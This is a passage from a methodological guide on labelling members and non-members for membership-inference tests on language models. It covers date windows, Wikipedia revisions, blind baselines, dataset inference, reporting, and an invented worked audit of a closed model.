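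A narrow window also makes the labels depend heavily on the exact cutoff. Suppose data collection ended half a month earlier than the tester believes, and a source publishes at a steady rate. The table shows the effect for windows of different lengths on each side of the supposed cutoff. The last column uses the formula for random labelling errors.

| Length of each window | Average time gap | False labels among "members" | Share of the AUC's distance from 0.5 that remains |
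|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | 50% | 50% |
| 3 months | 3 months | 17% | 83% |
| 12 months | 12 months | 4% | 96% |

The tester therefore has to balance label errors against the time gap. Discarding texts from the uncertain weeks around the cutoff avoids the errors but widens the gap again.

OpenLLaMA avoids this problem because its training data are public. For a closed model, the uncertainty about when data collection ended can exceed the one-month window, as it did with FinCutBench's March-to-June range for GPT-5.6 Sol. If both windows fall before the actual end date, both groups may consist mostly of members, in which case even a perfect membership test would have an AUC close to 0.5. The tester could easily mistake this for evidence that the test doesn't work.

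The method also needs a source that publishes enough each month. ArXiv adds more than 10,000 papers a month and news sites publish constantly, but a tester interested in crime novels would find few in any one month. Results on papers from the last month before a cutoff also may not apply to older papers, which have had more time to be quoted and copied online.

### Old and new versions of the same article

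Wikipedia keeps every revision of a page, so evaluators can hold the subject constant while the date changes. Hallinan and colleagues used these revisions to build WikiMIA-2024 Hard, which pairs a page's 2016 summary with a recent one.

1. They collected random pages that existed on 31 December 2016 and had at least one edit in 2024 or later, leaving out stubs, lists and disambiguation pages. This gave them about 27,000 pages.
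2. They took the old and new summaries and required at least 25 words in each.
3. They kept pairs with an edit distance above 0.5, apparently measured as a share of the text's length, and a difference in length of no more than 20%.
4. They cut each summary to 256 words. Of the 1,040 pairs left, they sampled 1,000.

Only about 4% of the pages survived, so the set consists of pages with unusually heavy rewriting.

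Most attack results are close to or below the blind AUC of 0.577 that Emelyanov and colleagues measured. Across the four LLaMA models, the AUC ranged from 0.51 to 0.57 for the loss score and from 0.52 to 0.60 for Min-K% Prob. The highest AUC for any attack was 0.64.

Some labels are ambiguous because the versions overlap. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) calls exact-match rules brittle because they count near-copies of training text as unseen. Under its stricter definition, a non-member has no near-copy in the training data.

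The edit-distance filter in WikiMIA-2024 Hard compares the new summary only with the 2016 version. Suppose an editor completely rewrote a summary in 2019, and someone corrected a typing error further down the page in 2024. The page would pass every filter above, but a model trained on a 2023 copy of Wikipedia could have seen the "new" summary word for word and might never have seen the 2016 summary labelled as a member. The labels for this pair would then be reversed.

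A tester can reduce this problem by checking each page's revision history. A summary is a safer non-member if it was written after the model's release and differs substantially from every earlier version of the page. For the member, the tester can use the version that was current at the model's effective cutoff. Fewer pages would qualify, and copies of the text on other websites could still cause errors.

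Pairing also allows a more sensitive measure than the ordinary AUC, which mostly compares the old summary of one page with the new summary of an unrelated page. The tester can count how often the old summary scores higher than the new summary of the same page. This largely removes the effect of differences in difficulty between subjects, but any general change in Wikipedia's style since 2016 can still affect the result.

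### Keeping only texts that a classifier can't separate

If a blind classifier can tell the groups apart, a tester can discard the texts it classifies confidently. Let π(x) again be the classifier's estimate of the probability that x is a member. The tester keeps x only if

|π(x) − 0.5| < h

for a small h. If π(x) were the true probability and the groups were the same size, a text with π(x) = 0.5 would be equally likely in either group, so the remaining members and non-members would have the same distribution. In practice, π(x) reflects only the differences the classifier has found.

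*Evaluating SURP MIA performance on code samples* (Jónsson, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tests the SURP attack on 100,000 Java files from GitHub. It labels the files by comparing them with The Stack v2, the code collection used to train the two target models, StarCoder2-3B and Mellum-4B. Half the files match a file in the collection exactly and count as members, and the other half have no exact or near match. The two groups still differ, partly because the evaluation files were collected later than the training data, a problem that also affects date-labelled sets. The Stack's builders also meant to exclude code with restrictive licences, so the members are files that their filter missed.

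Jónsson trained a word-count classifier on half the files and applied the selection to the other half. The last two columns give the blind AUC of this classifier and of a new one trained on the selected files.

| Files kept | Number | Original classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50,000 | 0.915 | 0.915 |
| h = 0.10 | 6,176 | 0.524 | 0.666 |
| h = 0.05 | 3,360 | 0.518 | 0.656 |
| Only misclassified files | 6,836 | 0.217 | 0.874 |

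A new classifier finds differences in the selected files that the original classifier had given little weight. A tester who checked the files with the original classifier would miss this and think the problem solved, because the files were selected for having uncertain scores from that classifier, which puts its AUC near 0.5. Halving h discards almost half of the remaining files and brings almost no improvement.

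Keeping only misclassified files barely helps. Jónsson attributes this to differences throughout the dataset. The low AUC of 0.217 suggests another cause. The selection keeps members that look like non-members and vice versa, so a new classifier can learn the old rule in reverse.

On the files selected with h = 0.10, the loss score, Min-K% Prob and a variant called SURP had AUCs between 0.58 and 0.63 across the two models. The blind baseline's AUC was about 0.66. Jónsson concludes that the attacks exploit differences between the groups and don't detect membership. It is plausible that they exploit such differences, since Min-K% Prob's AUC on StarCoder2-3B fell from 0.693 to 0.614 after the selection. But an AUC below the blind baseline's doesn't rule out a small membership signal.

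Selection also leaves an unusual sample. Jónsson kept 12% of the files in the filtered half, and these had the fewest features typical of either group. On WikiMIA, where the blind AUC is 0.99, even fewer texts would remain.

Rare differences can also remain, as unusual characters did when LAION-MI's builders selected captions this way. *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless describes LAION-MI's members and non-members as having identical distributions.

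### Estimating a jump at the cutoff

Language changes gradually over time, but membership should change abruptly when data collection stops. Regression discontinuity, a method from economics, uses this kind of contrast to study cases where a cutoff decides who receives something, such as an income limit for a welfare payment. People just above and just below the limit are otherwise similar, so a sudden difference between them is probably due to the payment.

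*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) applies the method to a language model's vocabulary. The algorithm that builds the vocabulary ranks candidate word fragments and keeps those above a chosen cutoff. Fragments just above and just below the cutoff are comparable, so a jump in the model's behaviour at the cutoff measures the effect of being in the vocabulary.

For membership, date takes the place of rank. A simple version fits a straight line to the scores on each side of the cutoff:

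sᵢ = α + τDᵢ + β(tᵢ − c) + γDᵢ(tᵢ − c) + εᵢ

Here sᵢ is the membership score of text i, tᵢ is its date and c is the cutoff. Dᵢ is 1 for texts dated before the cutoff and 0 for later ones. The slope is β after the cutoff and β + γ before it, and εᵢ is the remaining variation. The jump τ is the difference between the two lines at the cutoff. If the scores are normally distributed around the lines with standard deviation σ, the jump corresponds to an AUC of Φ(τ / (σ√2)).

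Meeus and colleagues proposed techniques inspired by this method, but their one-month arXiv experiment uses only part of it. They sampled papers close to the cutoff and directly compared those from before it with those from after it, without fitting lines or estimating a jump. The full method could also remove a steady trend within the window.

Fitting a separate line to each window makes the estimate of the jump, τ, less precise, because a fitted line is least certain at its ends, where the jump is measured. With n texts spread evenly over each window, the standard error of τ is about σ√(8/n), twice that of a simple difference in means. For 13,000 papers on each side, the standard error is 0.025σ.

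The size of the jump also depends on how suddenly the training data end. Let g(t) be the average score that texts from date t would have without training, p(t) the share of them in the training data, and δ the average increase in score from training. Then

average score at date t = g(t) + δ · p(t)

If g is smooth, the jump is δ times the sudden drop in p at the cutoff. Suppose training raises scores by δ = 0.1σ, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.53. If the developer collected every text up to the cutoff and none afterwards, the jump is 0.1σ, or four standard errors in the arXiv example. It shrinks to 0.05σ, or two standard errors, if the developer collected only half of the texts up to the cutoff.

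Now suppose the collected share falls steadily from half to zero over the six months before the cutoff, because crawlers take time to reach new pages. The average score then falls by about an extra 0.008σ per month, with no jump, and an ordinary change in topics could cause the same decline. Combining several crawls and dumps in a training set, which also blurs the model's effective cutoff, can easily produce this gradual pattern. The method therefore suits a source that the developer copied in full on one known day, but outsiders seldom know that this happened.

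An event near the cutoff can cause the opposite error. The release of GPT-4 two weeks after the arXiv cutoff in RedPajama brought new vocabulary into papers, and those papers might be harder for a model to predict whether or not it had trained on the earlier ones. One check is to repeat the estimate with a model that trained on neither group. Pythia models trained on the Pile, which dates from 2020, so a jump in their scores in March 2023 would have to come from the texts. Another check is to look for jumps at dates when no model's data collection ended.

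### Dataset inference with unpublished text

An author may have text that nobody else has seen, which provides better non-members than text chosen by date. Dataset inference uses such text to test whether a model was trained on a whole collection, such as the author's published books. *LLM Dataset Inference* describes a version of this method for language models.

1. The author provides published passages that the developer may have used (the suspect set) and unpublished passages of the same kind (the validation set).
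2. A tester divides each set at random into parts A and B.
3. The tester computes 52 membership scores for every passage in part A. Many are variants of one another.
4. A linear regression on part A learns to predict 0 for suspect passages and 1 for validation passages, which gives more weight to the scores that separate them best.
5. The tester applies the regression to part B and uses a t-test to check whether the suspect passages have a lower average than the validation passages.
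6. The tester repeats this with ten random divisions and combines the p-values.

The method works because small differences add up over many passages. If the combined score is normally distributed and separates individual passages with a given AUC, the test statistic for n passages in each group is about

t ≈ √n · Φ⁻¹(AUC)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. This gives the following p-values for a single division.

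| AUC for single passages | 100 passages per group | 1,000 passages per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.00004 |

An AUC of 0.55 is of little use for judging one paragraph, but it can be strong evidence about 1,000.

The paper tested the method on Pythia models and all 20 parts of the Pile. When the suspect set came from the training data and the validation set from the held-out data, every p-value for the 12-billion-parameter model was below 0.1. For more than half of the parts, about 100 passages were enough. When both sets came from the held-out data, no p-value was below 0.1.

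The rule for combining p-values is strict, which makes the absence of false positives less surprising. It is

p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₀)

so ten p-values of 0.01 combine to 0.096, only just below the threshold of 0.1.

Many of the p-values were around 10⁻³⁰ or lower, which is more puzzling. By the formula above, that requires an AUC of about 0.64 for single passages, but the common scores stayed below 0.6 on most parts of the Pile. Combining 52 scores may explain some of this. A leftover difference between the training and held-out files could also contribute. Running the same comparison on a model that had not trained on the Pile would reveal such a difference, whereas comparing two held-out samples would not.

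The test can't distinguish membership from other differences between the author's two sets. The p-values in the table would be the same if the model had trained on neither set and the AUC of 0.55 came from a difference in style. The regression makes a false positive more likely because it picks out whichever scores best separate the two sets. *LLM Dataset Inference* therefore requires the suspect and validation passages to come from the same distribution, and the validation passages to have stayed private.

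The paper suggests that an author could use rejected drafts of a chapter as the validation set. Drafts match the published version in author and subject, but the author had reasons to reject them, and editors have corrected and polished the published text. A draft may also share whole paragraphs with the published chapter, so it would be partly seen and the test would be less sensitive. Unpublished work from a later period would bring back the time gap.

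Banaei and colleagues show why close matching matters even when the tester controls the training. They repeated a stage of OLMo 2's training with some documents replaced, and used the official model as the control. Training on the inserted documents also changed how well the model predicted related text that it had not seen. They therefore compared each inserted document with a matched unseen one, using 4,832 pairs from arXiv, Wikipedia and Stack Exchange in their main analysis. If an author's validation passages come from a different field or genre than the published ones, training on other people's work in the author's usual field could make the published passages look like members.

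An author who plans ahead can meet the matching requirement by random assignment. Someone with 1,000 finished short pieces could pick 200 at random to keep private and publish the rest. Any difference in a model's scores between the two groups, beyond chance, would then have to come from publication, because the developer trained on either the published pieces or copies or quotations of them. The author could also use the private pieces to measure how often a membership test wrongly flags their writing, without knowing the model's cutoff.

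Running the test on a closed model is still difficult, because most of the 52 scores need the model's loss and many commercial services return only text. *LLM Dataset Inference* proposes that a trusted third party, such as a law enforcement agency, get the access needed. This would also protect the private passages. An author who sends them through an ordinary commercial service gives the developer a copy, so they may no longer count as unseen when the author tests the developer's next model.

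## Choosing a labelling rule and reporting the result

How to label the texts depends on what the result is for. Someone comparing membership tests can pick any target model, so they have little reason to pick one with secret training data. An outside auditor of a commercial model has to test that model, even if its training data is secret. Someone who only needs exam questions that a model hasn't seen doesn't need members.

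| Purpose | Labels needed | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Compare membership tests | Members and non-members that differ in nothing else | Random held-out split, training order or planted text, on an open model |
| Audit a closed model from outside | Members and non-members for that model | Dates, with closely matched texts and a blind baseline |
| Find out whether a model trained on one author's work | Unpublished texts comparable to the published ones | Random choice, made in advance, of which pieces to publish |
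| Select benchmark questions the model hasn't seen | Non-members only | Questions written after the model's release |

### Comparing membership tests

Date labels can reverse the ranking of two tests. Yi and Li tried two versions of a test that samples a model's next word many times at each point in a text. One version counts exact matches with the real word, and the other gives credit for similar meaning. Exact matching did better on WikiMIA, with average AUCs of 0.78 to 0.80 against 0.72 to 0.73, but worse on MIMIR, with 0.62 to 0.64 against 0.69 to 0.71.

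Older scores also ranked differently on the two benchmarks. With the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia models, ReCaLL had an AUC of 0.861 on WikiMIA's shortest texts, compared with 0.635 for the loss score. On MIMIR's Wikipedia texts, ReCaLL had 0.652 and the loss score had 0.664. Yi and Li used MIMIR's strict overlap filter, which creates its own shift between seen and unseen text, so the MIMIR ranking is confounded too.

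A fair ranking of tests needs a set such as MIMIR with the mild filter and without GitHub, or one based on training order. AUCs on these sets are often so close to 0.5 that telling two tests apart takes thousands of texts. Planted text can help, because the tester can compare the tests at a level of repetition where they clearly differ. For example, Min-K%++ and the loss score differed clearly on *Hubble* book passages inserted 16 times.

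### Auditing a closed model

Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, distinguish audits done with the developer's help from audits done without it. If the developer helps, the auditor can take members from the training data and non-members from newly written private documents. If the developer doesn't help, they suggest using older public text from common training sources as presumed members, and private or post-cutoff text as non-members.

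Private documents are the safest to label "unseen", but they may be a poor match for the members. Comparing old Wikipedia pages with unpublished office memos, for example, would mostly measure the difference between encyclopedia articles and memos. An auditor should therefore start from the presumed members and look for non-members of the same kind, using a narrow date window around the cutoff or matched versions of the same pages.

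The blind baseline should come before the membership test, because it needs no queries to the model. Tests that work from generated text alone need many. For 226 short passages, Niu and colleagues sent GPT-5-Chat about 240,000 requests, which cost $267. If the blind AUC is 0.97, the auditor can rebuild the set before paying for queries. If it is around 0.6, weighting may be worth trying. If it is near 0.5, the auditor has reason to go ahead with the membership test.

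### Selecting benchmark questions

For a benchmark, the only harmful labelling error is to call a question unseen when the model has trained on it. The safest protection is to use questions written after the release of the model version under test. If the benchmark compares several models, the questions should be newer than all of them.

Both the question and the page it appears on have to be new. A 2026 exam may reuse a problem from 2015 with different numbers, so the builder should search for earlier versions. If the model can search the web, the builder should also turn search off or keep the answers offline, because the model could otherwise look up an answer it never trained on.

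The time gap can't inflate an AUC here because there are no members to compare with, but it can still mislead anyone who adds members back. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions from 2023 correctly and 65% of questions from late 2026. The model may do better on the older questions because it trained on them, or because the newer ones are harder or concern events missing from its training data. To measure contamination, the benchmark's builder could publish a random half of the questions and keep the rest private. A later model that does much better on the published half has probably trained on it.

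### What to report

A reader should be able to check each label and see how much the two groups differ. A report on a date-labelled evaluation should give:

- the exact model version and the dates of the queries (Yi and Li list version names, and warn that results may change for models available only under an alias, such as "gpt-5-chat-latest");
- which date the tester used for each text (event, page creation, page version or crawl), and where that date came from;
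- whether the dividing date is the training cutoff or the release date, and who stated it;
- the evidence for the member labels and, separately, for the non-member labels;
- whether an earlier revision or a paraphrase counts as the same text;
- the period left out around the cutoff, and how many texts that removed;
- the number of texts, and the number of documents they came from;
- which texts the tester used to train or tune the attack or to write its prompts, none of which should be among the texts scored;
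- the blind score and the attack score on the same texts, using the same measures;
- the AUC with a standard error or confidence interval;
- the TPR at a low FPR, with the number of non-members above the threshold.

The last item matters most for small sets. With 113 non-members, as in the GPT-5-Chat experiment, an FPR of 1% corresponds to one false positive.

### A worked audit

In this invented example, a company releases a closed model in July 2026 and states a training cutoff of 31 March 2026. An auditor builds two sets to find out whether a membership test can detect the model's training data.

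The first set has 300 Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 and 300 pages about events after the model's release. The second has mathematics abstracts from arXiv, 500 from the month ending 15 March and 500 from the month starting 16 April. The auditor leaves out the month around the cutoff in case the stated date is slightly wrong.

| | Old and new Wikipedia pages | Narrow window on arXiv |
|---|---|---|
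| Texts in each group | 300 | 500 |
| Blind AUC | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| Attack AUC | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Standard error at chance | 0.024 | 0.018 |

The standard error comes from counting pairs. If both groups' scores come from the same distribution, every ordering of the n₁ + n₂ scores is equally likely. The number of pairs in which the member scores higher then has a variance of n₁n₂(n₁ + n₂ + 1)/12. The AUC is that number divided by n₁n₂, so its standard error at chance is

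SE = √((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 · n₁ · n₂))

With 500 texts in each group, this is √(1001 / 3,000,000) = 0.018.

On Wikipedia, the attack's AUC of 0.74 is ten standard errors above chance. That rules out luck, but the time gap between the seen and unseen text could still explain the result, since a classifier that never queried the model separates the two groups far better. The auditor therefore can't conclude either that the attack detected membership or that the test failed.

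On arXiv, the AUC of 0.53 is 1.6 standard errors above chance. If the scores carried no information, an AUC at least this far from 0.5, in either direction, would occur about one time in ten. A one-sided test would put the result almost exactly at the usual 5% threshold, which is a good reason to choose the type of test before seeing the scores. The approximate 95% interval runs from 0.49 to 0.57, so the result is compatible with both chance and the weak signals researchers have found on open models.

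Suppose the attack flags 5 of the 500 non-members and 8 of the 500 members at a given threshold. The FPR is 1% and the TPR is 1.6%, but a difference of three texts could easily be luck.

More texts would make the result clearer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true AUC of 0.53 with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the auditor needs a standard error of about 0.03 / 2.8 = 0.011, which requires roughly 1,450 texts in each group. At the price per passage that Niu and colleagues paid for GPT-5-Chat, that would cost about $3,400. Even then, if the blind AUC were 0.52, the auditor could not tell whether a small change in topics had produced most of the signal.

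The formula also assumes that the texts are independent. Suppose the 500 texts in each group were five passages from each of 100 papers, and the scores of passages from the same paper had a correlation of 0.3. The variance would be about 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as large, and the standard error would rise from 0.018 to 0.027. Resampling whole papers accounts for this correlation, and it also works when the AUC is far from 0.5, where the formula no longer applies.

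The auditor could reasonably write that the Wikipedia result can't be interpreted and that the arXiv result gives no clear evidence of membership. It would be wrong to write that the model did not train on arXiv, because a true AUC of 0.56 would appear as 0.53 if the developer had collected only half of the earlier abstracts.

### Reading a paper from 2026

Papers proposing new membership tests still report results on WikiMIA in 2026, often alongside results on MIMIR. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (Ke, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and *Gap-K%* (Kwak and Kim, 2026) both report results on the two benchmarks for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model.

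ETD, a test from Ke and colleagues, adjusts the loss for the model's uncertainty about each token, so that low loss counts for more where many tokens were plausible. Gap-K% measures how far the real token's log-probability falls below that of the token the model rated most likely, and concentrates on the stretches of text where this gap is largest.

| Experiment | Score | WikiMIA | MIMIR, Wikipedia only |
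|---|---|---|---|
| ETD | Loss | 0.658 | 0.562 |
| ETD | Min-K%++ | 0.702 | 0.603 |
| ETD | ETD | 0.708 | 0.590 |
| Gap-K% | Loss | 0.644 | 0.535 |
| Gap-K% | Min-K%++ | 0.722 | 0.579 |
| Gap-K% | Gap-K% | 0.745 | 0.586 |

The WikiMIA figures are averages over four text lengths for ETD and three for Gap-K%. Ke and colleagues compare their test with seven others, and Kwak and Kim compare theirs with five. All of these tests query the target model, so neither comparison includes a blind baseline.

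With a blind AUC of 0.99 on WikiMIA, the figures for that set can't show that either new test detects members better than Min-K%++.

The MIMIR figures are better evidence. With 1,000 texts in each group, the standard error of the AUC at chance is 0.013, so both new tests score about seven standard errors above 0.5. Kwak and Kim used the mild filter, for which Meeus and colleagues found a blind AUC of only 0.516 on Wikipedia, so Kwak and Kim's AUC of 0.586 supports a small membership signal. Their lead of 0.007 over Min-K%++ is hard to interpret without a confidence interval for the difference. ETD is slightly ahead of Min-K%++ on WikiMIA and slightly behind it on MIMIR's Wikipedia texts.

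Averages over all of MIMIR deserve a closer look because GitHub can raise them substantially. At an FPR of 5%, ETD identified 18.1% of members on average, compared with 16.6% for the best competing test. ETD identified 66.0% on GitHub alone, and without GitHub its average falls to 10.1%, practically the same as the 10.0% for Min-K% Prob.

Results for separate text lengths can depend on very few texts. Ke and colleagues describe ETD as more robust on long passages because its AUC on WikiMIA rose by 0.02 between 128 and 256 words, while Min-K%++'s fell by 0.05. But WikiMIA has only 82 texts of 256 words, so the standard error at an AUC of 0.5 is about 0.064, which is larger than either change.

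The paper's strongest evidence for ETD comes from a small randomized experiment. The researchers continued training the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo on 56 texts chosen at random from 111 of WikiMIA's recent texts, and left out the other 55. After eight passes, ETD's AUC was 0.031 higher than the loss score's, with a 95% interval from 0.009 to 0.061. Both groups were equally recent, so dates can't explain the improvement. The result applies only to text the model had just trained on eight times, not to a page it saw once during pretraining.

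A reader should also check which version of MIMIR a paper used. If this is unclear, the paper's AUC for the loss score can help identify the version. On Wikipedia text and a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the loss score had an AUC of 0.528 with the mild filter (Kwak and Kim) and 0.664 with the strict one (Niu and colleagues). An AUC of 0.65 for a new test would be impressive with the mild filter but unremarkable with the strict one.

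The labels must also be correct for the model being tested. In *From Unfamiliar to Familiar*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a classifier on 30% of the labelled texts, using the gradients each text produces in the target model. With Pythia-6.9B, it reached an AUC of 0.92 on WikiMIA and 0.65 on MIMIR's Wikipedia texts. With LLaMA-7B, the AUC on the same MIMIR texts was 0.64. But MIMIR's labels come from the Pile's split, and Meta trained LLaMA on its own later copy of Wikipedia without regard to that split, so the labels don't apply to LLaMA. The classifier probably learned some other difference between the two groups of texts. A blind classifier trained on the same 30% would be the natural comparison.

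Claims about closed models need the most care. Niu and colleagues report an AUC of 0.910 for GPT-5-Chat on WikiMIA-25, without a blind baseline, and conclude that outsiders can audit commercial models in practice. Their test compares how well the model predicts a passage when it follows seven presumed members and when it follows seven presumed non-members. On WikiMIA-25, the member prompt contains Wikipedia text from 2015 and 2016, and the non-member prompt contains text from 2025. A model given passages from 2025 may predict other text from 2025 better regardless of what it trained on.

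An experiment by Yi and Li supports this explanation. Their test also puts a prompt of presumed non-members before each passage. On WikiMIA's 32-word texts, it had an AUC of 0.70 with Pythia-6.9B when the prompts came from WikiMIA's recent pages, but only 0.51 when they came from older Wikipedia text that MIMIR labels unseen. The 0.70 probably depended on the prompts sharing the date or subject of WikiMIA's non-members. Pythia had trained on neither kind of prompt, so if the test worked by contrasting seen with unseen text, the older prompts should have worked too. Yi and Li instead attribute the fall to a mismatch in domain and recommend prompts from the same domain as the test, but both kinds of prompt came from Wikipedia.
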